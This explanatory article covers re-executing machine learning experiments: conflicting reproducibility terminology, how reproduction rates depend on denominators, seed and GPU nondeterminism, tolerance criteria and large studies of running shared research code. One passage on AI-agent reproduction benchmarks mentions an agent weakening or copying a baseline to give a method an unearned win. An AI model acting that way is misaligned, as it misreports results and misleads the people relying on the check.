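# Independent re-execution and artifact evaluation of machine learning research

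## What it means to re-execute a machine learning result

Independent re-execution means that someone other than a paper's authors runs its experiments again and compares the results with the published ones. Nearly all machine learning experiments run on computers, so in principle anyone with the right files could repeat them. Artifact evaluation is an organised form of this check, in which a committee, usually working for a conference, examines the artifacts that authors submit with an accepted paper. An artifact is anything the authors release so that others can check their work, such as code, data, trained models, settings or logs.

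The idea is older than the current wave of machine learning. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces the phrase "reproducible research" to a 1992 paper from the group of Jon Claerbout, who worked on seismic data at Stanford. From at least 1990, Claerbout required his doctoral students to prepare their theses so that a colleague could rebuild the figures with a single command. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, approved badges for checked artifacts in 2016, and machine learning researchers began a community reproduction challenge in 2018. The amount of work to check has also grown. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, found that the number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose tenfold, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

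### The parts of an empirical claim

Suppose that a group of researchers builds a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to recognise handwritten digits. They report an accuracy of 98.7% on 10,000 test images, against 98.2% for the best earlier method. Six things stand behind the figure of 98.7%:

- The data are images of digits with their correct labels, split into a set for training and a separate set for testing.
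- The code defines the model and the training procedure.
- The configuration holds the settings for this particular run, such as how many times the program passes over the training images, how large a correction it makes at each step, and the random seed that fixes its "random" choices.
- The trained weights are the millions of numbers that training leaves behind. They are the finished classifier.
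- The evaluation script feeds the test images to the classifier and counts the correct answers.
- The number is the script's output, 9,870 correct out of 10,000, which the authors copy into a table.

The computer and the software libraries matter too, and so do details that look trivial. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) uses the example of digit recognition, where preparing the images includes finding each digit's centre of mass and moving the digit to the middle. He points out that the result might not hold if such steps were done in a different order.

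Gundersen separates the outcome of an experiment (here, the label the classifier assigns to each image) from the analysis (the accuracy) and the interpretation (that the new method beats the old one). A second team might get different labels on a few dozen images and an accuracy of 98.6%, and still reach the same conclusion. Gundersen would call the experiment "analysis reproducible" but not "outcome reproducible". If the second team measured something else, such as the error rate on badly written digits alone, and reached the same conclusion, the experiment would be "interpretation reproducible".

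A checker therefore has to choose in advance a single number or comparison to reproduce, called the target result. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems reproduce papers. One of its targets is a test accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a standard set of satellite images, under one named configuration.

### The terms and their conflicting uses

Re-execution, in the narrow sense, means that someone else runs the authors' released code. Reimplementation means writing the method again from the paper, without that code. Reproduction is a possible outcome of either activity, in which the checker obtains the published result again within a stated tolerance, the largest difference from the published value that still counts as a match. Replication tests the same claim with new data, a new setting or a new design. For the digit classifier, that could mean collecting digits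 from a new group of writers and testing whether the new method still beats the old one.

Other writers use these words differently, some in opposite senses. Barba sorted the literature into three camps. Economists and political scientists mostly use "replication" for everything. A large group, following Claerbout, uses "reproduce" for running the original code on the original data and "replicate" for a new study with new data. A smaller group swaps the two meanings, and Barba traces much of that usage to a 2009 contribution by Drummond at a machine learning workshop. The ACM's 2016 badge scheme also used the swapped meanings.

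*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), by a committee of the US National Academies, sided with Claerbout's usage. It ties reproducibility to the same data, code and conditions, and replicability to studies that each obtain their own data. According to the ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the National Information Standards Organization recommended that the ACM align its terms with those of the wider scientific community, and the ACM's publications board voted to swap the two definitions. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 use the old definitions (version 1.0), and later badges use the new ones (version 1.1). Because the ACM left the original documents unchanged, "Results Replicated" on a PDF from 2018 means what "Results Reproduced" means now.

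| Usage | A second team uses the authors' artifacts | A second team works independently |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | reproducibility | replicability (requires new data) |
| ACM, to 14 May 2020 | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since 15 May 2020 | reproducibility | replicability |
| The journal ReScience, as Barba quotes it | reproducing | replicating (requires new software) |
| Gundersen | reproducibility | reproducibility |

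Even after the vote, *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* describes the published definitions as sometimes contradictory. It defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies. The table also has a gap in the middle that matters a good deal for machine learning. Writing new code and running it on the original public dataset counts as "replicating" a result under the ACM's definitions, but fits neither of the National Academies' definitions. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, fill this gap by distinguishing "dependent reproducibility", a check with the original code and data, from "independent reproducibility", a reimplementation. In their scheme, outsiders who rerun code without examining whether it correctly implements the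 experiment achieve only "external repeatability".

### Release levels and what a check can show

What a checker can do depends on the materials released with the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues distinguish three levels, and had an AI classifier sort papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference into them. Of the 687 papers that the classifier fully verified, 33% came with code, data and trained weights, 44% had code and data without weights, and 13% had public data but no code. The remaining tenth were either blocked by missing materials or not empirical. Anything behind a payment, a sign-up form or a request for permission counted as unavailable.

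Gundersen's older scheme has four types, R1 (text only), R2 (text and code), R3 (text and data) and R4 (text, code and data), and does not treat weights separately. This hardly matters for a digit classifier that trains in minutes, but when a model takes weeks of computing to train, outsiders who cannot retrain it need the weights to check its results.

A checker who has the code, data and weights can load the finished classifier and run the evaluation script. If the result is again 98.7%, the number follows from those weights, that script and those images. The match does not show whether the training procedure leads to such weights, or whether some test images were also in the training set, which would produce the same inflated number every time. The checker also needs to read the script because, as Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) warn in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing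 for a Machine Learning Conference*, a script may rebuild a table from saved numbers without rerunning the experiment.

Without weights, the checker has to train the model again. A match is then stronger evidence than one obtained with released weights, because it shows that someone else can use the code and configuration to train an equally good classifier. One bad run does not refute the paper, though, because training involves chance. In an extreme example cited by Desai and colleagues, Pham and colleagues found that 16 identical training runs of LeNet5, a small and well-known network, ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

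When authors release no code, others can check the result only by reimplementing the method. Success is most informative in this case, because two programs written separately are unlikely to share the same accidental bug. Gundersen describes a trade-off in which sharing more makes a result easier to check but makes a successful check less general. Rerunning the same code on the same data supports the hypothesis only for that code and data.

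A re-execution can fail because the paper leaves out a detail that the method needs, because the original result is wrong, or because the checker made a mistake, and the failure can look the same in each case. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce highly cited AI papers and acknowledged that their own implementations may contain bugs. They got no result for two of the papers and could not tell whether the text lacked detail or they lacked the knowledge to follow it.

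Checkers also make simpler mistakes. In *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015) tested whether they could obtain the code behind published papers and build it into a working program. Volunteers then rechecked their verdicts in public. Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"* lists 34 artifacts that the volunteers found did build, despite being reported as failures, and two whose failure was confirmed. People probably looked first at the verdicts they doubted, and 63 other reported failures were not rechecked, so the ratio is not an error rate for the study. It does show that a careful team can report dozens of failures that were not the authors' fault. At the ICML 2026 conference, according to Dong and colleagues, organisers withdrew a finding that a paper was incorrect after they noticed that the reproduction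 had compared running times in different units.

Not every failed run calls for a correction. Dong and colleagues used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. In the first round, 85 checks did not succeed, but in 68 of them the system found no reason to ask the authors for anything. For instance, restricted data or a very long experiment can prevent a full run even if the authors made no error. Three of the 48 successful checks, however, warranted a clarification or a repair.

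Researchers disagree about how much plain re-execution is worth. Gundersen argues that running the same program on the same hardware means only that "someone else pushes a button", which has "little if any value", although he grants that using a different computer with different software adds some useful variation. In the first version of its *Artifact Review and Badging*, the ACM conceded that a check with the authors' own artifacts is "a weak form of reproducibility", but defended it as an important first step. The best reply, summarised by Barba, comes from the statistician David Donoho and his co-authors. If a reimplementation gives a different answer, the only way to find out why is to compare the two programs and their data in detail, which requires both teams to have kept and shared them. Running the released code therefore provides a reference point for interpreting stronger tests,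 even though it is a weak test of the claim itself.

Desai and colleagues rank checks by rigour, from repetition up to replication with a new design, and propose that when results conflict, findings from the higher levels should generally take precedence. This rule suits successes better than failures. A successful replication is more informative than a successful rerun, but a failed replication has more possible causes than a failed rerun, because the checker has built more of the experiment.

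### Why there is no single reproduction rate

The share of machine learning papers that reproduce depends on which papers are counted in the denominator. In an invented sample of 100 papers, 60 have released code, the code runs for 40 of those, and 25 of the 40 give a result that matches the published one. The share that reproduces is then 25% of all the papers, about 42% of those with released code, and about 63% of those whose code runs.

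| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All papers in the sample | 25 / 100 | 25% |
| Papers with released code | 25 / 60 | 42% |
| Papers whose code runs | 25 / 40 | 63% |

All three rates are correct. A paper picked at random from the sample has a 25% chance of leading to a confirmed result. The chance is 42% if the paper has a code link and 63% if the software also works. None of these rates is the share of papers whose claims are true, partly because the 40 papers without code were never tested.

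A study's reproduction rate depends on which papers it counts and what it counts as success. Gundersen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited papers and excluded eight that needed data or hardware they could not obtain. They spent up to 40 working hours on each of the other 22, and reproduced six fully and five partly. They report a rate of 50%, which is 11 of the 22. Counting all 30 papers would lower it to 37%. Counting only full successes would give 27% of the papers attempted, or 20% of those selected. What the papers shared made an even larger difference. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 that shared data alone (33%).

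Collberg and colleagues checked whether research code would build, but not what it produced, so their rates don't measure whether results can be reproduced. They started with 601 papers and kept the 402 whose results rested on code. They could obtain and build the code within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the 402, and for 48.3% when they allowed extra effort. The share rises to 54.0% if it includes papers whose authors said the code would build. Coakley and colleagues mistakenly cite the 48.3% as a share of all 601 papers. The correct share of the 601 is about 32%, which matches the 30-minute rate only by coincidence.

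Coakley and colleagues estimate that the reproducibility of AI research rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They used a language model to record which papers shared code and data, then, without running any experiments, applied the rates from the study by Gundersen and colleagues, which were 86% for papers with both and 33% for papers with data alone. In 2024, 64% of empirical papers had open code and data and another 27% had open data alone, which gives 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.64. The remaining 9% used private data and count as not reproducible; excluding them would raise the estimate to about 70%. The trend towards sharing is well documented, but the 86% rests on only seven papers, which makes the estimate more uncertain than the treatment of private data does. A standard 95% confidence interval for six successes out of seven is roughly 49% to 97%.

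### The order of work

A checker who wants an interpretable answer usually works from the cheapest evidence to the most expensive:

1. Choose the target result and the tolerance before running anything.
2. List what the authors released, open every link, and settle the release level.
3. Install the code in a clean environment, often a container (a packaged file system with the software that the experiment needs), and confirm that the data are the version the authors used.
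4. Evaluate the released weights if there are any, and read the script to make sure that it computes the number. Then train the model again if the budget allows.
5. Write the method anew from the paper if there is no code, or if there is reason to doubt the code. If the full experiment costs too much, look for a smaller run or for records of the original one.
6. After a mismatch, check the setup for mistakes and ask the authors about it before blaming the paper. Report papers that nobody could attempt separately from papers that failed.

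## Deciding in advance what counts as a match

A checker who picks the tolerance after seeing the new number can turn almost any outcome into a match or a failure. The checker therefore has to write down the target result and the rule for judging it before the first run. Choosing them takes some work, because a typical paper contains dozens of numbers and few authors state how close a second run's results should be to theirs.

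### Choosing the target result

Authors usually emphasize their largest model or full set of benchmarks, but a smaller experiment in the same paper often supports the same claim. For each of the 100 papers in their benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the configuration that needed the least compute to establish the paper's central empirical claim, along with its reported value. They fixed both before any AI agent started work.

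The EuroSAT target comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SharpZO*, who adapt CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to new classification tasks. CLIP itself stays unchanged. The method tunes only a short prompt that goes into the model along with the names of the classes. It does so by running the model forwards and comparing the outputs, without backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust a model. Yang and colleagues tested this on many tasks and with several versions of CLIP, and Salunkhe and colleagues reduced it to one entry:

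- **Configuration:** CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, tuned on 16 labelled images for each of EuroSAT's ten classes.
- **Metric:** accuracy, in percent.
- **Data:** the EuroSAT test set.
- **Value:** 79.42%.
- **Kind of target:** a point estimate, which means that the new value has to land near the published one.

The authors' run took 12.7 minutes on one A100 graphics processor (GPU), which Salunkhe and colleagues convert to 0.07 hours on a newer H100. At their assumed rate of $2 per H100-hour, a hundred repeats with different seeds would cost about $14. With a target this cheap, the checker can measure how much the result varies by chance, which is rarely affordable for a paper's main experiment.

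But a small target covers only part of the claim. A match at 79.42% would confirm one number for one dataset and one encoder. Yang and colleagues also claim higher accuracy than earlier methods that avoid backpropagation, such as BBT, BlackVIP and ZIP. To test that, a checker would also have to write down the strongest competitor's accuracy on EuroSAT and run both methods. Of the 100 targets in the benchmark, 62 are point estimates like this one, 21 are baselines that the method must beat and 14 are thresholds that it must clear. One is the size of an improvement, one is a range, and one has no stated kind. Most of these checks therefore test whether a number can be reproduced, including in papers whose main interest is a comparison.

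### Why two correct runs differ

A new random seed changes the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and any random alterations to the images, so training ends with a slightly different model. Seeds can also decide which examples go into the training set. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) separates this "data seed" from the "model seed" and varies one while holding the other fixed. The distinction matters for SharpZO because it trains on only 160 images, and a checker whose code draws a different 160 is running a different experiment.

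Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the effect of each source of randomness separately. They used five tasks, including image classification, image segmentation and two language tasks with BERT, an early language model. For each source, they trained with 200 different seeds and kept everything else fixed. They also fixed all the seeds and trained another 200 times to measure the remaining numerical noise. The experiments took about eight years of GPU time.

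Resampling the data caused the most variation. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. Repeating the search for good settings, such as the learning rate, caused on average about as much variation as the starting weights. The total variation was similar in size to the typical gap between one published record and the next. The models are small and old, so these amounts may differ for newer ones, but a checker should not assume that a gain of half a point exceeds the noise.

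Fixing every seed does not guarantee identical output, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, 1230 plus 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4. In double precision, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0, while doing the subtraction first leaves 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives both examples and reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums.

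A GPU divides long sums among many cores. In some operations, each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition and the last digits of the result can change from run to run. Training a language model often includes such an operation, in the backward pass of the attention routine. Repeatability can also depend on the software version. According to Thinking Machines Lab, one method of adding numbers across several GPUs is repeatable on Nvidia's Hopper chips from version 12.8 of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software. A different GPU or a new release of a library may also split a sum differently, so two machines can produce different results even when each gives the same result on every run.

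### Language models at temperature zero

Rounding differences are easiest to see in language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token affecting those that follow. Checkers often set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes results repeatable by giving four models the same questions on 12 setups. The setups combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) of 8, 16 or 32.

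The standard deviations of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, were as follows for two of the models. Only the first reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Benchmark | 16-bit numbers (bfloat16) | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 |
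| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, which partly explains the first figure. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so small errors have more chances to change which word is chosen. In one example, a run gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

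Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to parallel threads that add numbers in varying order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this for text generation. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got results identical to the last bit. They also found that generating text normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. They attribute the differences to batch size instead, because the software splits sums differently for small and large batches. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at the time. Yuan and colleagues' measurements also fit this explanation, since changing the batch size or the GPUs changes the order of additions in a repeatable way.

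To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, have since built on this method.

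Even with these routines, changing the GPU or software version can alter the output. A checker who evaluates a language model therefore needs to record the number format, the batch size, the type and number of GPUs, and the software versions. A checker who uses a commercial service controls none of these.

### How much difference to expect from chance

A standard error calculated from the size of the test set is the wrong tolerance for deciding whether a reproduction matches. If a model classifies 80% of 1,000 test images correctly, the binomial formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of 1.26 points and a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points. That interval describes how much the accuracy might change on 1,000 new images from the same source. In a reproduction, both runs use the same 1,000 images, so the difference between their accuracies doesn't come from which images were drawn. If the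 checker only re-evaluates released weights, the difference should be close to zero. A gap of two points would point to an error in the setup, even though it lies inside the interval.

When the checker trains the model again, the gap in accuracy depends on the images that only one of the two models gets right. If the seed had no effect on which images a model gets right, accuracy would never change. If outcomes varied independently from image to image, the standard deviation across seeds would be at most 1.26 points. It can exceed that when errors come in groups, for instance when an unlucky run confuses two whole classes. The 16 LeNet5 runs that Pham and colleagues compared are an extreme case. The size of the test set isn't enough to determine which situation applies, so someone has to train with several seeds and measure the spread.

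Bouthillier and colleagues nevertheless recommend varying the data too, and found that the binomial formula accurately predicts the effect of resampling the data. They were asking whether one method is better than another on data of a given kind. For that question, or for a replication on newly collected images, the calculation should include sampling error.

An invented case shows how seed variance becomes a tolerance. The authors train with three seeds and report a mean accuracy of 79.4%. The checker trains with three seeds as well, and on both sides the standard deviation across seeds is 0.6 points. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

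0.6 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.49 points.

For a 95% band, the checker multiplies this by 2.78, which comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The more familiar 1.96 would be too small because the 0.6 is estimated from only six runs. The band is then about 1.4 points on either side, so a new mean of 78.3% falls inside it and 77.2% falls outside.

Ten seeds on each side would narrow the band to about 0.6 points. If the paper reports a single run, the standard error rises to 0.69 and the factor to 4.30, because the spread can be estimated only from the checker's three runs. The band widens to about 3.0 points. With one run on each side, the checker cannot compute a band unless someone has measured the spread elsewhere. The checker can fix the number of seeds and the formula in advance, but not the exact width, which depends on the results.

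A wide band also makes it easier to pass. With a new mean of 78.3%, the difference is −1.1 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.5 to +0.3. If the checker decided beforehand that a loss of three points would matter, this is a match, because the whole interval lies within that limit. If the checker chose two points instead, the result is inconclusive and the checker needs to run more seeds.

Published error bars can save some of this work, but they are scarce and often ambiguous. In the list of 100 targets by Salunkhe and colleagues, only four values have a plus-or-minus figure. Such a figure may be the standard deviation across seeds (0.6 in the example) or the standard error of the mean (0.35), and a checker who confuses them sets the wrong tolerance.

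### Criteria in use

**Exact match** suits results that involve no chance, such as the memory a program occupies or a count over saved predictions. It can also work when released weights are run on the same hardware and software. It would reject nearly every correct reproduction that involves retraining the model.

A percentage band is easy to set in advance and needs only one run. Salunkhe and colleagues use the original paper's tolerance if it gives one and otherwise allow 5% of the published value. For SharpZO, any result from 75.4% to 83.4% counts as a match. This rule is lenient for high accuracies and strict for small numbers. A result of 92.4% matches a target of 97.3% despite nearly three times as many errors, while a target of 6.30% allows a difference of only 0.3 points. In 76 of their 400 runs, an agent carried out the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance, and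 the team could not separate agent mistakes from the effects of random seeds and hardware.

**Overlapping intervals** are a common visual test in which the checker draws a 95% interval around each mean and accepts the result if the two overlap. The test is more lenient than it looks. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.6, each interval extends 1.5 points either side of its mean, so means up to 3.0 points apart pass, although the band for the difference was only 1.4 points.

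**The same ranking** means that the new method still beats the baseline. For these targets, Salunkhe and colleagues require a strict win with no tolerance, so 41% against 40% passes. They also require proof that the agent ran the baseline, since a weakened or copied baseline would give the method an unearned win. A single pair of runs can give the wrong order. If the true advantage is 0.5 points and each method has a standard deviation of 0.6, the order will reverse in about 28% of pairs. Bouthillier and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which one method counts as better only if its probability of winning a single run is high enough.

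**The coefficient of variation** measures how closely results agree, without classifying them as a match or a mismatch. It is the standard deviation of the original and repeated results divided by their mean. Anya Belz, a researcher in language technology, has advocated a version with a correction for small samples. She also leads a series of shared tasks in which teams repeat published evaluations of language systems. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the fifth round. The measure allows comparisons between studies that use different scales, but it depends on how the results are expressed. Accuracies of 98% and 97% give a coefficient of 0.7%, while the same results written as error rates of 2% and 3% give 28%.

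These criteria can contradict each other. Suppose the invented case also includes a reported baseline of 77.0%, and two checkers repeat the comparison, again with three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.6. Checker A gets 77.2% for the method and 77.9% for the baseline, and Checker B gets 73.0% and 69.0%. The coefficients in the last row omit Belz's correction.

| Criterion | Checker A | Checker B |
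|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no | no |
| Within 5% of 79.4% | yes | no |
| Within the 1.4-point band | no | no |
| 95% intervals overlap | yes | no |
| Method beats baseline | no | yes |
| Coefficient of variation | 2.0% | 5.9% |

Under the 5% rule, only Checker A has reproduced the paper, but if the claim is that the method improves on the baseline, only Checker B has. Checker B's numbers are lower for both methods, which suggests a shared cause such as different data preparation, though the method still beat the baseline. In Checker A's results the baseline leads by 0.7 points, which is within the noise, so A can conclude that the improvement did not reappear, but not that the baseline is better. For a paper like this, the checker should make the ranking the main criterion, run enough seeds to trust it, and use the distance from 79.4% to look for differences in the setup.

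## Running the authors' code as released

After fixing the target result and the tolerance, the checker tries to get the target number from the authors' own code, changing as little of it as possible. The code is usually in a repository, an online project folder, most often on GitHub. The attempt often fails. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, spent about 650 hours on the code behind 100 papers from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Of the 100 code packages, 40 ran in full, and only 14 of those gave the published results.

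### From the repository to the number

GitHub stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits, each with its own identifier. Authors often keep editing after publication, so the code on the project's front page may differ from the code behind the paper. The checker therefore picks one commit and records its identifier. This is usually a commit that the authors marked as the paper's version or, if they marked none, the last one before publication. Using the newest version can be risky. Muttakin and colleagues found that only 18% of packages ran in full when their authors had updated some parts but not others that depended on them.

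The checker next reads the instructions, usually in a readme file, to find the exact command for the target result. Before running anything, the checker compares the command's settings with those in the paper. Some repositories give no command, so the checker has to use file names such as "main.py" or "run.sh" to guess where the program starts. Muttakin and colleagues allowed two hours for this. Other repositories contain only a readme, and *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) counts these as empty.

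The checker then installs the software in a clean environment, because on a computer that already has the right libraries, the code can run even if the authors forgot to list them. The checker installs the exact versions the authors gave. When the authors gave none, Muttakin and colleagues used versions from two years before publication, to allow for the time between an experiment and its paper. For a 2020 package with no stated operating system, they used the latest long-term release available in 2018. Machine learning libraries change quickly, so the date of the chosen commit is probably a better guide. Some installers can exclude packages released after a given date.

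Before the full run, the checker does a small test by training for a few steps on a few hundred examples, saving the model, loading it again and running the evaluation script. This can catch errors, such as a missing results folder, that would otherwise crash the program after three days of training. The accuracy from the test is meaningless. The checker then runs the target experiment with the planned number of seeds.

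Throughout, the checker logs every change to the code. For the digit classifier that reported 98.7%, an invented log might look like this:

| Change | Reason | Could it alter the accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed an older version of a numerical library | The program crashed on starting | Unlikely |
| Replaced a folder on the first author's computer with a local one | File not found | No, if the images are the same |
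| Cut the batch size from 256 images to 64 | The GPU ran out of memory | Yes |
| Wrote a script to centre the digits | The repository had none | Yes |

If this run gives 97.9%, the last two changes are the first things to check. The checker can undo the effect of the smaller batches by adding up the corrections from four batches of 64 before applying them. This gives the same correction as one batch of 256, apart from rounding, unless the network also computes statistics within each batch. The centring script is harder to rule out because only the authors know how their own script worked.

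Edits that look harmless can change how a model is trained. Muttakin and colleagues changed one setting so that the number of processes matched the number of GPUs in their machine. In many training programs the batch size applies to each GPU separately, so the same edit would also change how many examples go into each update to the model's weights. Readers couldn't tell this from a log entry that read only "adapted to our hardware". Git, the software underlying GitHub, can save the differences between the original commit and the edited code as a file, which lets others judge the changes.

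### Studies that ran shared code in bulk

Five well-known studies have built or run large collections of shared research code, but none sampled machine learning papers. Collberg and colleagues tried to build computer systems software. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022) ran programs in R, a statistical language, from the Harvard Dataverse, an archive that mostly holds social science. Muttakin and colleagues ran software engineering packages, although some train or test language models. The other two studies ran notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output.

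| Study | Sample | Time limit and repairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and colleagues | 402 papers whose results rest on code | 30 minutes, then extra effort | 32.3% built in 30 minutes, 48.3% with extra effort |
| Trisovic and colleagues | 9,078 R files from 2,109 packages, 2010 to 2020 | One hour per file and five per package; automatic repairs | 25% of files finished as released, 40% after repairs |
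| Muttakin and colleagues | 100 packages from papers of 2015 to 2024 | Four hours of troubleshooting if documentation was poor; any repair by hand | 40% ran in full, 24% in part |

The R percentages leave out files that reached the time limit. In the test without repairs, Trisovic and colleagues got a result for 7,659 files, of which 952 finished, 2,878 crashed and 3,829 ran out of time. The 25% is 952 out of the 3,830 that finished or crashed. If the files that ran out of time count as unsuccessful, the rate is 12%. Some of them would have finished with more time, so the rate for users willing to wait longer is above 12%.

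A program made simple repairs to the code, removing file paths that only existed on the author's computer, converting unusual text encodings and adding commands to install missing libraries. The repairs didn't break any file that had worked before. Each file was tried with versions of R from 2015, 2019 and 2020, and counted as a success if it ran under any of them.

Trisovic and colleagues also report a 56% success rate when they take each file's better result from the tests with and without repairs, but this figure is misleading. Compared with the repaired test alone, successes rose only from 1,472 to 1,581. Errors fell from 2,223 to 1,238, largely because a file that crashed in one test and timed out in the other counted as a timeout, and timeouts were excluded from the success rate. The abstract gives 56% as the share of files that *failed* after repairs, whereas the table implies 60%.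 The 40% success rate for the repaired test is safer to quote.

Automatic tests also have trouble with files that depend on each other. The program wasn't given the intended order, so it could run the last step of an analysis first and record a crash that someone following the instructions would have avoided.

Muttakin and colleagues worked by hand, which removes that problem but limits the sample. One of them attempted all 100 packages and failed with 37. A second then tried those 37 and got one to run in part. The second attempt makes it less likely that the failures came from one person's mistakes, though two people from the same team may overlook the same things.

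Newer packages did not consistently run more often than older ones. The two packages from 2015 and the two from 2016 all failed to run in full. In 2021, 8 of 11 packages ran in full, compared with 10 of 20 in 2023, 7 of 22 in 2024 and 15 of 43 in the remaining years combined. These groups are small, so the peak in 2021 may be due to chance, but the results do not support the idea that code fails only because it is old.

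Of the 40 packages that Muttakin and colleagues got to run, only 13 ran without modification. Eleven took less than two hours, 18 took between two and eight, and 11 took longer. The abstract gives the share that needed little effort as 17.5%, which would be seven packages instead of 11. By either count, a checker with half an hour per paper would have given up on many packages that run.

With notebooks, a program can check the results as well as whether the code runs, because the original output is saved beside the code. João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues (2019) attempted to run 863,878 notebooks from GitHub, written for all kinds of purposes. About 24% ran without errors and 4% gave the same results. Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen (2024) did the same for notebooks linked to biomedical papers. For 10,388 of them, every listed library could still be installed. Of these, 1,203 (about 12%)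 ran without errors and 879 (about 8%) gave identical results.

### What machine learning repositories contain

Evidence about machine learning code came largely from inspecting repositories without running them, at least until AI agents began to run papers' code in bulk in 2026. For the position paper *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) followed the GitHub links in papers from three large machine learning conferences, covering ICML from 2014 to 2024 and ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024. The 2024 papers led to 1,008 repositories for ICML, 898 for ICLR and 1,568 for NeurIPS. A program then checked each repository's top folder for standard files.

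Of the ICML 2024 repositories, 95% had a readme, but only 39.2% had one of the two usual files that list the required libraries. NeurIPS asks authors for such a file, yet its repositories included one no more often than those of the other two conferences. About a quarter of ICML repositories came as installable packages, which can list their requirements elsewhere, so the 39.2% figure understates how many authors documented their software. But it also includes files that list libraries without version numbers. Wolter and Veeramacheneni examined the repositories in 2025, so their counts reflect any later improvements. Wolter, Veeramacheneni and Hoyt (2025) extended the survey to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) and the software papers of MLOSS, and also conclude that researchers often neglect good software practice.

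Released code may not cover the whole experiment. The position paper *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) used a language model to sort repositories from leading computer vision and machine learning conferences. In one set of 2,701 accepted papers, 1,851 linked to code. Of these, 946 had code for training the model and 1,071 had code for testing it, so nearly half lacked the code a checker would need to retrain the model.

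Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, looked at the problems that users ran into. On GitHub, anyone can report a problem with a project by opening an "issue". Li and colleagues started from 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026, collected the issues from their repositories, and had a language model pick out those about reproducing the paper. They found 7,553 such issues for 1,149 papers, and sorted them into four categories:

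- **Immediate crash:** the program fails on starting, for example because a library is missing.
- **Late crash:** the program fails during training or evaluation, for example because the GPU runs out of memory.
- **Silent wrong setup:** the released configuration, data, weights or evaluation procedure differs from the paper's, even if every script runs.
- **Silent wrong number:** the program finishes but its result disagrees with the paper's.

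Silent setup errors made up 52% to 59% of the issues in each group of papers. In one issue, a user asked whether the readme's test command was wrong, and another user replied that the command for real data looked like a copy of the one for simulated data. Such an error can waste more time than a crash because no message alerts the user to it.

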